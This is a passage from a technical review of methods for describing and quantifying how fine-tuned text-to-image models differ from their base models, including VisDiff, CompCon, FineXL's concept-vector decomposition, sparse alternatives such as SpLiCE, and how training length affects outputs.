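A third option skips both and works on embeddings. VisDiff's version computes the mean embedding shift by subtracting the average embedding of B's sample from that of A's, then has BLIP-2's language model turn the result into a sentence. This works when A has something that B lacks, since "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart", but it fails when one thing replaces another, because "cat" minus "dog" has no clear meaning. The method is well suited to matched pairs from a model that has learned a style, because most of the content cancels, but Dunlap and colleagues tested it only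 on unpaired sets.

### One pair or many

Some older captioners are built to compare just two images. Wang and Gao gave two of them, Diff Caption and Chg2Cap, one image from a base model and one from a fine-tuned model. One captioner returned "No difference", and the other returned "some trees have been removed and a road appears at the top". Chg2Cap was designed to find that kind of change in aerial and satellite images.

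A better captioner would avoid mistakes like these but would still have only one image from each model. Suppose 60% of the fine-tuned model's images are grainy and 30% of the base model's are. If the two images in a pair are independent, only the fine-tuned model's image is grainy in 42% of pairs, only the base model's is in 12%, and the two don't differ in grain in the remaining 46%. A perfect captioner given one pair will miss the change or get it backwards 58% of the time. Over 100 pairs, the imbalance of about 42 to 12 is easy to see. Matching the seeds changes these percentages but does not remove the problem.

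Showing a VLM one pair at a time is fine as long as there are many pairs and a later step checks the answers against all of them. For example, Wang and Gao's system, FineXL, queries the VLM once for each probe prompt, pools the suggestions and then compares them with the mean embedding shift.

CompCon, the method in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, shows the VLM several images from each model for the same prompt, one model's in the top row and the other's in the bottom row. The paper's experiments used 50 prompts, with three images per model for each. Compared with a single pair, several images make the VLM less likely to mistake a chance detail for a difference between the models, because a dog that happens to face left in one image is less likely to do so in all three.

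### Wording the instruction

Much of VisDiff's long instruction to GPT-4 lists mistakes to avoid. It rules out lists in brackets and descriptions that begin with "more of" or "presence of". It corrects "More realistic images" to "realistic images", and "various nature environments like lakes, forests, and mountains" to "nature". These rules are needed because the ranker, CLIP, compares a description with one image at a time. A comparative such as "more realistic" therefore has nothing to refer to, and a list mixes several claims that should have separate scores.

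Wang and Gao use a much shorter instruction. They show the VLM two images and ask, "which image style is more characteristic of Image 1 than Image 2?" The VLM must reply with a list of single-word adjectives or simple phrases. Short answers are easier to separate into aspects, which FineXL then scores individually. A single adjective such as "vibrant" can describe a change of colour, but some changes need a whole phrase, such as "artworks placed on stands or in frames".

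The word "style" in that question also affects the answer. A VLM that follows the question closely will barely describe a new face or a recurring object, and Wang and Gao note that the instruction has to change when a model has learned a subject. They tested shorter and longer wordings, and the errors in FineXL's results hardly changed. However, all the models in that test had learned styles, so the test does not show what happens when the question is about the wrong kind of change.

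CompCon's instruction is a better starting point when nobody knows what the model has learned. Its suggested points of comparison are subjects, objects, human features, background, style, composition, and biases and errors in generation. It covers both models at once, with attributes of at most five words each, so a second run with the sets swapped is unnecessary.

### Stable Diffusion 1 and 2

The best-known use of VisDiff on image generators compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The procedure would be the same for a base model and its fine-tuned copy, although version 2 is not a fine-tuned copy of version 1. Dunlap and colleagues used 1,634 images made from PartiPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, to propose differences, and 10,000 made from users' prompts in DiffusionDB to check whether the differences held for new prompts. Because both models received the same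 prompts, they gave GPT-4 the image captions in pairs, each with its prompt. The captions came from LLaVA-1.5, whose descriptions are about ten times as long as BLIP-2's.

In slightly shortened form, the five top descriptions of version 2's images and their separation scores were:

| More true of version 2 | PartiPrompts | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| vibrant colours | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| colourful, dynamic collages | 0.70 | 0.71 |
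| reflective surfaces | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| strong colour contrast | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| artworks on stands or in frames | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The scores barely changed on the new prompts, which is good evidence that the differences are not peculiar to PartiPrompts. But the same CLIP encoder produced both columns, so the similar scores are not evidence that the words are right. Dunlap and colleagues therefore checked two of the findings without CLIP.

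For colour, they measured average saturation, which was 112.61 for version 2 and 110.45 for version 1 on PartiPrompts, and 97.96 and 93.49 on DiffusionDB. Version 2 was more saturated, as expected, but only by about 2% and 5%. Either this small average increase is fairly consistent across images, or CLIP associates "vibrant" with more than saturation, such as contrast or the number of colours.

For frames, they ran an edge detector and looked for straight white lines, 5 to 20 pixels thick and over 300 pixels long, in images 512 pixels wide. It found such lines in 13.6% of version 2's DiffusionDB images and 5.4% of version 1's. This is the more convincing check, since it uses no trained encoder and the gap is large. Even so, it does not fully explain the separation score. If a feature is simply present or absent, a perfect detector of it has an AUROC of

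$$0.5+\frac{p_A-p_B}{2},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of images with the feature. For the white lines this gives 0.54, well below the 0.66 in the table. The edge detector may have missed dark frames and stands, or CLIP may have been responding to something else, such as pictures that look like photographs of artworks.

The negative prompt may also affect the results. This text replaces the empty prompt in guidance and so pushes the picture away from whatever it describes. Both models ran with the same negative prompt, which included "cropped" and "out of frame". They may respond to those words differently, so it would be worth repeating the frame count without them.

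Wang and Gao later compared the same two versions using FineXL, with Stable Diffusion 1.1 as the base model. The aspect "Vibrant and contrasting colors" scored 0.34 for version 2.1 and 0.18 for version 1.4. They regard this as agreement with VisDiff, and it is, but the two results are not independent. Dunlap and colleagues had already reported almost exactly the same phrase. The encoders are also similar. FineXL used CLIP and VisDiff used OpenCLIP, which were trained separately on different collections, but both learned by matching web images to their captions. If people online tend to call busy digital art "vibrant" whatever its saturation, both encoders have probably learned the same association. The saturation measurements therefore support the finding on colour better than FineXL's score does.

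### "A modern artistic style"

Descriptions can also be accurate but uninformative. Wang and Gao give the example of a model fine-tuned to produce more vivid and more abstract images, which a VLM might summarise as "a modern artistic style". When they ran VisDiff and GSCLIP on images from a fine-tuned model, the outputs were similarly vague: "artistic renderings of scenes" and "stylized or illustrated portraits".

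A ranker doesn't penalize such vague phrases, because it scores phrases by how well they separate the two models' images. In a simplified embedding space, let vividness and abstraction be two directions at right angles. Fine-tuning moves the average image by one unit in each, and individual images scatter normally around the average with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. The gap between the models' averages is then 1 along "vivid" and 1 along "abstract", but $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, along a phrase whose embedding lies halfway between the two. The separation score is about 0.76 for each of the precise words and 0.84 for the vague phrase.

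So "a modern artistic style" wins because it overlaps with both changes, but it is too broad to name either one. A model whose images had become only more vivid, or only more abstract, might well receive the same description. Someone who wants vivid colours in otherwise realistic pictures could not tell from it which of these models to download. The phrase also doesn't indicate how large the change is, so a faint change and a drastic one can get the same description.

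The ranking can also favour descriptions that are too specific. When VisDiff compared images of flying birds with images of flying aeroplanes, it ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to outliers in the similarities, which is a little surprising because AUROC depends only on their order. They also found that small changes in phrasing can alter the similarities a lot and that CLIP is poor at judging positions, such as whether a plant is to the left of a couch.

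### What stronger vision-language models improved

CompCon, published in 2025, has GPT-4o examine the images directly instead of relying on captions. In a test where only one set of pictures had venetian blinds, VisDiff proposed "wooden floor" as the difference, while CompCon proposed "striped window blinds". The paper attributes VisDiff's misses to captions that lack fine detail, especially when the two images show much the same scene. Matched pairs from a fine-tuned model and its base usually show similar scenes, so examining the images directly should help there too.

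CompCon's proposer can also be wrong fairly often with little effect on the result. When the researchers withheld the images for a quarter of the queries, so that GPT-4o had to guess, the accuracy of the discovered attributes fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The proposer needs to suggest a correct attribute only once for the ranker to find it. But CompCon uses the same OpenCLIP network as VisDiff for ranking, so it improves only what it proposes and how it counts, and it still misses differences that CLIP can't detect.

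*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the ranker with SigLIP 2, a newer pair of image and text encoders. Its proposer, Qwen3-VL, accepts many separate images, so they don't need to be shrunk into a grid. With this proposer, proposing from images worked about as well as proposing from captions, and subtracting embeddings was still much worse than either.

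Truetsch and colleagues also tested whether a modern VLM makes the ranker unnecessary. They gave Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set and had it both find and rank the differences. This was much faster and did nearly as well on clean sets. But when they shuffled the two sets together, removing any difference between them, the VLM still reported the original difference 35% of the time. It had apparently separated the pictures into two kinds and assigned each kind to a different set. With a fine-tuned model, this error would present ordinary variety in the outputs as an effect of training. The ranker mostly prevents this because it averages over each set.

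Changes that affect few images are still hard to describe. In the same study, accuracy held up until about half the images in each set were irrelevant to the difference, and then dropped quickly. But a description with a low separation score can still be true. When the researchers compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, three of the eight top descriptions scored between 0.54 and 0.55, and annotations or public statistics supported all eight. They compared cropped pictures of individual pedestrians instead of whole street scenes so that small details wouldn't get lost. If an adapter seems to have changed only faces, comparing just the faces from matched pairs could help in the same way.

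Another approach is to describe each model's images separately and then compare the descriptions. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that could write the descriptions. It generates questions about ten randomly chosen images, forms a hypothesis from the answers, and uses OpenCLIP to check it on the whole set. If a specific hypothesis such as "golden yellow" fails, the system falls back on a more general one such as "warm color". The next question depends on what has been confirmed, and the final output is a paragraph about the set's content, background and style.

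Such a paragraph is pleasant to read, but Riccio and colleagues keep a statement only if it holds for at least 80% of the images, so it would omit the white borders found in 13.6% of Stable Diffusion 2's images. Truetsch and colleagues similarly object that descriptions of a set without a reference tend to be either trivial or endless. With the base model's images as the reference, a method can ignore what the two models have in common.

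## Scoring each aspect of the change

FineXL is designed to replace vague summaries like "a modern artistic style" with a list of aspects and a numerical level for each, such as "vibrant" 0.50 and "abstract" 0.51. To calculate the levels, FineXL turns each aspect the vision-language model suggests into a direction in embedding space, then works out how much of each direction the mean embedding shift contains.

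### From a word to a concept vector

The obvious way to turn "vibrant" into a direction is to run the word through CLIP's text encoder. But that gives the embedding of a one-word caption, whereas the shift is a difference between images. Wang and Gao therefore make the concept vector a difference as well. They add the concept $C$ to every probe prompt, embed each prompt with and without it, and subtract:

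$$f(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[E_{\text{text}}(t_i+C)-E_{\text{text}}(t_i)\big].$$

For the prompt "a man on a moped", this means subtracting the prompt's embedding from the embedding of "a man on a moped, vibrant". The man and the moped largely cancel out, so the difference should represent vibrancy.

Researchers working on image editing had already matched differences in this way. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022) describes an earlier approach that rewards an editing model when its picture's embedding gets closer to the target text's, but meaningless changes to individual pixels can achieve that. The remedy was to compare the direction in which the picture's embedding moved with the direction from the old description's embedding to the new one's. *DeltaSpace* (2023) reports that such differences line up better across images and text than the embeddings themselves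 do. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space (the modality gap), and subtracting one image embedding from another, or one text embedding from another, removes much of this gap.

Wang and Gao's formula for the concept vector omits the division by $n$, as their formula for the shift does, but here their algorithm omits it too. With 100 prompts, following the algorithm literally would make every concept vector 100 times too long and every level 100 times too small. Their published levels go up to 0.90, so their code probably rescales the vectors.

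The scale of the concept vectors also affects what a level means. Suppose adding "vibrant" to a prompt moves its embedding by 0.2, adding "abstract" moves it by 0.4, and the shift contains 0.1 of each direction. With averaged concept vectors, the levels are 0.5 and 0.25, each a fraction of the word's average effect on a caption. If all concept vectors have length 1, both levels are 0.1. Two models can be compared on the same aspect using either scale, but whether a model became "more vibrant than abstract" depends on which scale is used.

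### The filter and the fit

Because the VLM makes suggestions for every pair of images, the pooled list contains many near-repeats. FineXL goes through the list one concept at a time:

1. It computes the concept vector.
2. It adds up the cosines between this vector and those of the concepts it has already kept. If the sum reaches a threshold, it discards the concept as redundant.
3. Otherwise it keeps the concept and recalculates the weights $w_i$ of all the kept concepts, choosing those that make $\lVert V-\sum_i w_i f(C_i)\rVert$ as small as possible. This is a least-squares fit, and the weights are the levels.
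4. It stops if the residual, the part of the shift $V$ that remains unexplained, is shorter than a chosen fraction of the shift's length.

Suppose the shift is (0.6, 0.5, 0.1), the vector for "vibrant" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "abstract" is (0.2, 0.98, 0). Only "abstract" has a nonzero value in the second position, so its weight must be 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. That contributes 0.10 to the first position, so the weight for "vibrant" is about 0.50. Both vectors are zero in the third position, so the residual is (0, 0, 0.1). Its length is 0.1, about 13% of the shift's length of 0.79.

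Projecting the shift onto each concept's vector separately would give 0.60 and 0.61. Those figures are too high because the two directions overlap slightly, and separate projections count the overlap twice, while the joint fit counts it only once.

Now add "vivid" at (0.95, 0.31, 0). All three concept vectors lie in one plane, so many sets of weights fit the shift equally well:

| vibrant | abstract | vivid | Length of residual |
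|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.1 |
| −0.93 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.1 |

According to the last row, the pictures became much more vivid, less vibrant and no more abstract. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the first row.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so near-synonyms rarely lie exactly in a plane with the other concepts. That makes the weights unique but not necessarily sensible. If the third number for "vivid" is 0.05 instead of 0, the best weights are −1.28 for "vibrant", −0.12 for "abstract" and 2.00 for "vivid". The residual is now zero, but the explanation is useless because it gives two near-synonyms large weights with opposite signs. This is why FineXL drops near-synonyms. If it has already kept "vibrant", the filter should reject "vivid", because the two have a cosine of 0.95.

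### Concepts as directions

FineXL's arithmetic relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*). In the classic example, the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) approximates CLIP embeddings as sums of a small set of vectors called "ideal words". If embeddings combine like this, a shift should split into its aspects.

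Wang and Gao also cite Park and colleagues for the claim that concepts with distinct meanings have vectors at right angles. The original result is narrower. It covers concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, and the experiments used the language model LLaMA-2. It also replaces the ordinary inner product with a "causal inner product", which in the experiments is

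$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}b,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the model's word vectors. Park and colleagues see no obvious reason for the ordinary inner product, on which cosines depend, to be meaningful in a language model. Training determines the word vectors only up to a linear transformation, and such a transformation can change the angles between concepts.

That objection is weaker here because CLIP's training uses cosines. But it takes them only between an image and a text, whereas FineXL's filter compares only vectors made from text.

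A right angle between two concept vectors is also weak evidence that the concepts are distinct. In 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP embeddings, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.03 is a poor reason to trust a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how the near-orthogonality of random vectors weakened the evidence from language models. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports finding the same orthogonality "practically everywhere", including where it should not occur. A cosine of 0.95 is still a good reason to discard a concept.

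Lee and colleagues list features that aren't directions, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. The strongest version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is therefore false. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. For instance, GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one test of analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen", but under 30% on a larger test. So the linearity of "vibrant" and "abstract" doesn't guarantee that hue, which also runs in a circle, is linear.

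### How well the encoders fit the assumptions

Wang and Gao measured three properties for CLIP and three similar pairs of encoders.

| Encoder | Text-image alignment | Linearity | Cosine between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| ALIGN | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

They chose CLIP as the best overall. It has the highest alignment, and ALIGN's lead in linearity is small. All four have low cosines between concepts, but so do random vectors, so that column is weak evidence.

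To measure linearity, they combined two concepts into one, such as "vibrant and abstract", and computed its concept vector. They then looked for the weighted sum of the separate vectors that came closest to it. The linearity score is the cosine between the combined vector and this sum. With the best weights, the combined vector, the sum and the leftover form a right-angled triangle, so the share of the squared length left unexplained is

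$$1-\cos^2\theta=1-0.79^2\approx 0.38.$$

About 38% of "vibrant and abstract" lies outside what "vibrant" and "abstract" can produce together. A cosine of 0.79 is an angle of about 38 degrees, a wider gap than the cosine might suggest.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank image and compared the embedding of the combined image with a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. Each weight was close to one half, as linearity predicts, but the cosine similarity between the combined embedding and the weighted sum was about 0.76, which leaves 42% unexplained (one minus the squared cosine). For captions joined end to end, the cosine was 0.88, which leaves 23% unexplained.

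Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, used pictures in which properties such as shape, size and colour vary independently. They averaged the embeddings of all pictures sharing a property to get a vector for it, then tested how well sums of these vectors reproduced each picture's embedding. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders, the sums explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variance, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Their score ignores information unrelated to the chosen properties, so it isn't directly comparable with Wang and Gao's. But the concepts add up only approximately in all these tests, so a small difference between two levels is probably not worth interpreting.

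The alignment score tests whether concept vectors can be made from text instead of images. Wang and Gao generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, with and without a concept in the prompt, and compared the resulting change in the image embeddings with the concept vector made from text. The average cosine was 0.72. It was lower with older generators, at 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.34 for version 1.4. Wang and Gao infer that a generator that followed its prompts perfectly would score higher still. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the generator's contribution to the remaining gap from CLIP's.

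Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so no weighted sum of text concepts can fully reproduce an image embedding. This is a reason to expect some of the gap to persist.

Imperfect alignment creates a problem for the fit. Suppose a model became more vibrant and changed in no other way, and that its shift has a cosine of 0.72 with the vector for "vibrant". Fitting that one correct concept leaves a residual of

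$$\sqrt{1-0.72^2}\approx 0.69$$

of the shift's length. FineXL would have to keep adding concepts to reduce the residual, although nothing else about the pictures had changed.

Levels also don't rise in proportion to the change they measure. In one experiment, Wang and Gao used an editing technique to add a moustache to faces at increasing strengths. At strengths of 3, 5, 7 and 9, the levels were 0.34, 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. The order is correct, but the step from 3 to 5 raised the level by 0.49 and the step from 7 to 9 by only 0.03. Levels of 0.45 and 0.90 therefore don't show that one model's faces have twice as much moustache as another's.

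### How many concepts it takes

The stopping threshold determines how long the explanation is. Wang and Gao tested eight values on models trained on their synthetic dataset, whose styles they had written. In the table, the threshold and the residual are fractions of the shift's length. The ranking error is the average number of places by which FineXL misplaced a model when sorting ten levels of fine-tuning from weakest to strongest.

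| Threshold | Concepts needed | Residual reached | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | never reached | 0.094 | – |
| 0.05 | never reached | 0.093 | – |
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.098 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 0.192 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 0.280 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.383 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.428 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.541 | 1.1 |

Wang and Gao chose 0.2, which uses 33 concepts. That is a lot for models that had each changed in one aspect, according to the design of the ranking test. A style such as "cartoon" involves several visible changes, but probably not 33. Many of the extra concepts likely compensate for the mismatch between text and images. Wang and Gao leave low-scoring concepts out of their charts, which makes the results readable, but the levels shown come from a fit that includes the omitted concepts.

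A threshold of 0.3 would have given the same ranking error with 19 concepts. Even 0.4 looks attractive if a person has to read the result, since it needs only nine concepts, though the ranking error rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The short lists also look better when measured by squared length. With nine concepts, the residual of 0.383 leaves 15% of the squared length unexplained, so they account for 85% of it, compared with 96% for 33 concepts.

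The residual never fell below about 0.09, and Wang and Gao conclude that some part of the shift can never be decomposed into concepts. But the embedding space has 512 dimensions, so any 512 linearly independent concept vectors would fit any shift exactly. The limit must therefore depend on which concepts the VLM proposed and the filter kept, not strictly on the embedding space. A residual of zero would not be a worthwhile goal anyway, because 512 irrelevant words could achieve it.

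### Opposites, cancellation and order

The redundancy filter is flawed because it adds up signed cosines, so a negative cosine makes a concept more likely to pass. If "dark" were exactly opposite to "bright", its cosine with "bright" would be −1 and it would pass easily, even though it adds no new direction. The weights would then again not be unique, because a weight of 0.5 for "bright" would fit exactly as well as 1.5 for "bright" and 1.0 for "dark".

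CLIP rarely represents antonyms as exact opposites. Bhalla and colleagues checked 71 antonym pairs and found an average cosine of 0.72, because CLIP embeds antonyms as closely related words. After they subtracted the average concept embedding from each word's embedding, the average cosine fell to 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so some pairs were probably below zero. FineXL's concept vectors are differences, so they should behave more like these centered embeddings, but nobody has measured the cosines between FineXL's vectors for antonyms.

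A more practical concern is that positive and negative cosines can cancel when summed. Suppose the filter threshold is 0.3 and FineXL has kept "vibrant" at (1, 0, 0) and "muted" at (−0.8, 0, 0.6). If "vivid" has a cosine of 0.95 with "vibrant" and −0.76 with "muted", the sum is 0.19. This is below the threshold, so "vivid" passes even though it nearly duplicates "vibrant".

The sum can also grow too large for a concept that duplicates nothing. Wang and Gao don't report their filter threshold, but if every pair of concepts had the average cosine they report, 0.03, the 33rd concept would have a sum of 32 × 0.03, or 0.96. A threshold high enough to admit that concept would also admit "vivid" immediately after "vibrant". A lower threshold would exclude "vivid", but it would also exclude later concepts just because the list was long.

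Using the largest absolute cosine with any kept concept would avoid all three problems. A better test is to fit the new concept vector as a linear combination of the kept ones and measure how much is left over. Fitting "vivid" with "vibrant" alone leaves about 10% of the squared length of "vivid", and adding "abstract" to the fit leaves nothing. This test also detects a concept that is a mixture of several kept concepts but not close to any one of them.

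The results also depend on the order of the list. Wang and Gao's formula for redundancy compares each concept with all the others, which would eliminate both "vivid" and "vibrant". Their algorithm compares each concept only with those already kept, so it keeps whichever of the two comes first. Suppose "vivid" is first in the earlier example and the filter threshold is again 0.3. The filter rejects "abstract", which has a cosine of 0.49 with "vivid", and also rejects "vibrant". The explanation is then "vivid" at 0.73, with a residual of 39%. If the VLM had suggested the concepts in a different order, the explanation for the same fine-tuned model would have been "vibrant" at 0.50 and "abstract" at 0.51.

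With a stopping threshold of 0.4, FineXL would stop there. With a threshold of 0.2, it would try other words to explain the part of the shift that "abstract" would have covered. It would also keep words that hardly improve the fit, because it only checks whether a new concept is redundant, not whether it improves the fit.

### Sparse decompositions

A sparse decomposition searches the whole list of candidates for a few concepts that together fit the shift well. One way to find them is orthogonal matching pursuit, which *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes step by step. It picks the concept with the largest absolute cosine with the residual, which at the start is the whole shift. It then refits the weights of all the concepts picked so far, computes the new residual and repeats.

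In the example, "vivid" has a cosine of 0.92 with the shift, "abstract" 0.77 and "vibrant" 0.76, so the procedure picks "vivid" first. "Abstract" best matches what remains. The refitted levels are 0.56 and 0.33, and the residual is 13%, regardless of the order of the list.

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a variant that gives candidates a bonus for coherence with those already chosen. The variant finds words for directions in CLIP's weights, where a group of related words such as "fleece" and "felt" helps identify a theme. The bonus would be counterproductive for a fine-tuned model, because it favours the overlap that FineXL tries to remove.

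SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues' method, solves for all the weights together. For an embedding $z$ and a matrix $D$ whose columns are concept embeddings, it minimises

$$\lVert Dw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i\qquad\text{with every } w_i\ge 0.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights to exactly zero. The vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions, with phrases removed so that no two have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Before the fit, SpLiCE reduces the modality gap by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding. The image average cancels when the input is a difference between image embeddings, as with the mean embedding shift.

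Bhalla and colleagues required non-negative weights because "less tiger" has no clear meaning. In FineXL, a negative level would also contradict the reason a concept was listed, which is that the VLM judged it more characteristic of the fine-tuned model. The constraint rules out the absurd last row of the table with "vivid". It also means a loss of colour has to appear as a gain in something like "monochrome", so the candidates must include such words.

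Bhalla and colleagues usually aimed for 5 to 20 concepts per image, partly because an earlier study found that people understand explanations best with fewer than 32. With so few concepts, SpLiCE preserved much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, but its reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP embeddings that has no meaning for people. If they are right, a large residual may be harmless, and FineXL's target of reducing it to 20% may be a mistake.

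SpLiCE's general vocabulary is a poor match for style because most of the concepts SpLiCE selects are nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun can carry the information of several adjectives, as "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit". SpLiCE might therefore assign "neon sign" to a model that has learned glowing colours, even if the model never draws one. Running the same fit with the VLM's suggestions as the vocabulary should work better, since they come from the images being compared.

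Sparsity also brings back the problem of vague phrases. Suppose the candidates include "modern artistic", with a vector of (0.77, 0.64, 0), halfway between "vibrant" and "abstract". A weight of 0.78 on this phrase alone fits the shift as well as "vibrant" and "abstract" do together, with a lower total weight. Both matching pursuit and a lightly penalised SpLiCE fit would choose it over the more precise words. FineXL has the same weakness if the phrase comes early in its list. Someone has to remove vague phrases from the candidates beforehand, because the fit can't distinguish one broad change from two specific ones.

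Two alternatives first learn from a collection of images. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) learns a set of concept directions at exact right angles to each other. Each weight is then a projection, so redundancy can't arise, but someone has to name the directions afterwards. GRACE, by Peirone and colleagues, keeps a vocabulary of words and trains a small network to reduce the weights of irrelevant ones, because synonyms otherwise cause too many concepts to register at once. Its weights can show what an embedding consists of, but because they always add up to 1, a faint change and a drastic one could get identical weights. GRACE would therefore need modification to supply levels.

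Even a sparse fit can be unstable when the vocabulary is large. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applied SpLiCE to CLIP text prompts before and after they were trained to classify images better. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". Reconstructing the trained prompts closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, took about 450 words.

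Trained prompts need not resemble any readable sentence, so they are a harder case than images. But Kamiya and colleagues point out that correlated words can replace one another in the fit, so some of the turnover may come from the method rather than the training. This is a good reason to decompose the shift directly rather than decompose each model's images and compare two unstable lists. Adding the weights of near-synonyms also helps. In the table with "vivid", the separate weights of "vibrant" and "vivid" vary widely from row to row, but their sums are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.68.

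## How training steps and data mixtures change the outputs

The levels that a method like FineXL reports depend on how long the model was trained and on which pictures. Researchers can vary both to produce models whose levels they know roughly in advance. Developers can track the levels during training to decide when to stop.

A training step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on one or a few pictures. It is different from the steps in which a finished model removes noise from an image. Training programs can save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. People also call these copies checkpoints, although they are stages of one model rather than separate models.

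### From faint traces to copied photographs

Ram, Neiman and colleagues, in *DreamBlend*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of a backpack and saved checkpoints between step 5 and step 1,000. They gave every checkpoint the same starting noise and the same prompt, for the backpack on a cobblestone street. At step 5 the model followed the prompt well but had not learned the backpack. By step 250 it drew the right backpack, but the surroundings had begun to change too, with tree bark like that in the training photographs replacing a bush from the step-5 picture. At step 1,000 the model produced one of the training photographs whatever noise it started from.

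The model's cross-attention helps explain this. At step 5 it linked each word of the prompt mostly to the part of the picture the word described. By step 250 it linked the trigger word to the backpack's logo and had started to link "cobble", "stone" and "street" to the backpack too. At step 1,000 it linked nearly every word to the backpack, so the street had no region of its own. Ram and colleagues call this catastrophic attention collapse.

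Ram and colleagues repeated the training for 30 subjects and examined 48 stages of each run. The subjects developed at such different speeds that the researchers considered it wrong to average their scores at a given step. The number of training steps is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

The earlier *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2023) covered more settings but fewer stages of training. It used 1,706 images of characters, scenes, toys and styles to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, and saved checkpoints after 10, 30 and 50 epochs (passes through the training set). With more epochs, the outputs generally looked more like the training images, but they were less varied and matched the prompt less closely. The scenes and toys had only 4 to 12 images per class, which the program repeated many times in each epoch. For these classes, nearly all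 the checkpoints from epochs 30 and 50 were overtrained, and their outputs had even become less similar to the training images.

Newer models go through similar changes, but not always in the expected order. In *T-LoRA*, Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for SDXL on a single picture of each subject and compared the outputs at 200, 500 and 800 steps. At 200 steps, an adapter trained on a picture of a cat was already adding a flower from that picture, although it still drew the cat incorrectly. Overfitting can therefore begin before a model has learned its subject, so the strongest change in an early checkpoint's outputs may be a side effect.

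### Training steps as known levels

To test FineXL on a single aspect, Wang and Gao needed models that had changed in the same way but to different degrees. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one style at a time and got ten levels of change by varying the number of training steps, for example from 20 to 200. They define the level as the divergence between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the base model's, and assume that it rises with every increase in steps until overfitting begins, though not necessarily in proportion.

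A formula from a study of data leaks shows why it might not. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, present FineXtract, a method for recovering training images. They approximate the fine-tuned model's distribution as

$$p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda},$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the training images and $\lambda$ grows from 0 towards 1 as training continues. Suppose that one number measures vividness and that both distributions are bell curves, with the training images half as spread out as the base model's. At $\lambda=0.2$ the average output has already moved half of the way to the training images. At 0.5 it has moved 80% of the way, and at 0.8 it has moved 94%. The level always rises, but most of the rise comes early.

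*Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the image encoder DINO to measure how similar outputs were to the training images as Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned with DreamBooth. The similarity rose quickly, fell as noisy patterns appeared in the outputs, then rose again until the model could only reproduce its training images. With more training images, the fall came later and was milder.

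Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model has narrowed its range to a few images before it can reproduce them reliably. If a half-finished picture contains something that doesn't fit, the model can no longer remove it. To test this, they added extra noise to a small region of a nearly finished picture. The base model removed the noise, but the fine-tuned model left a visible blemish.

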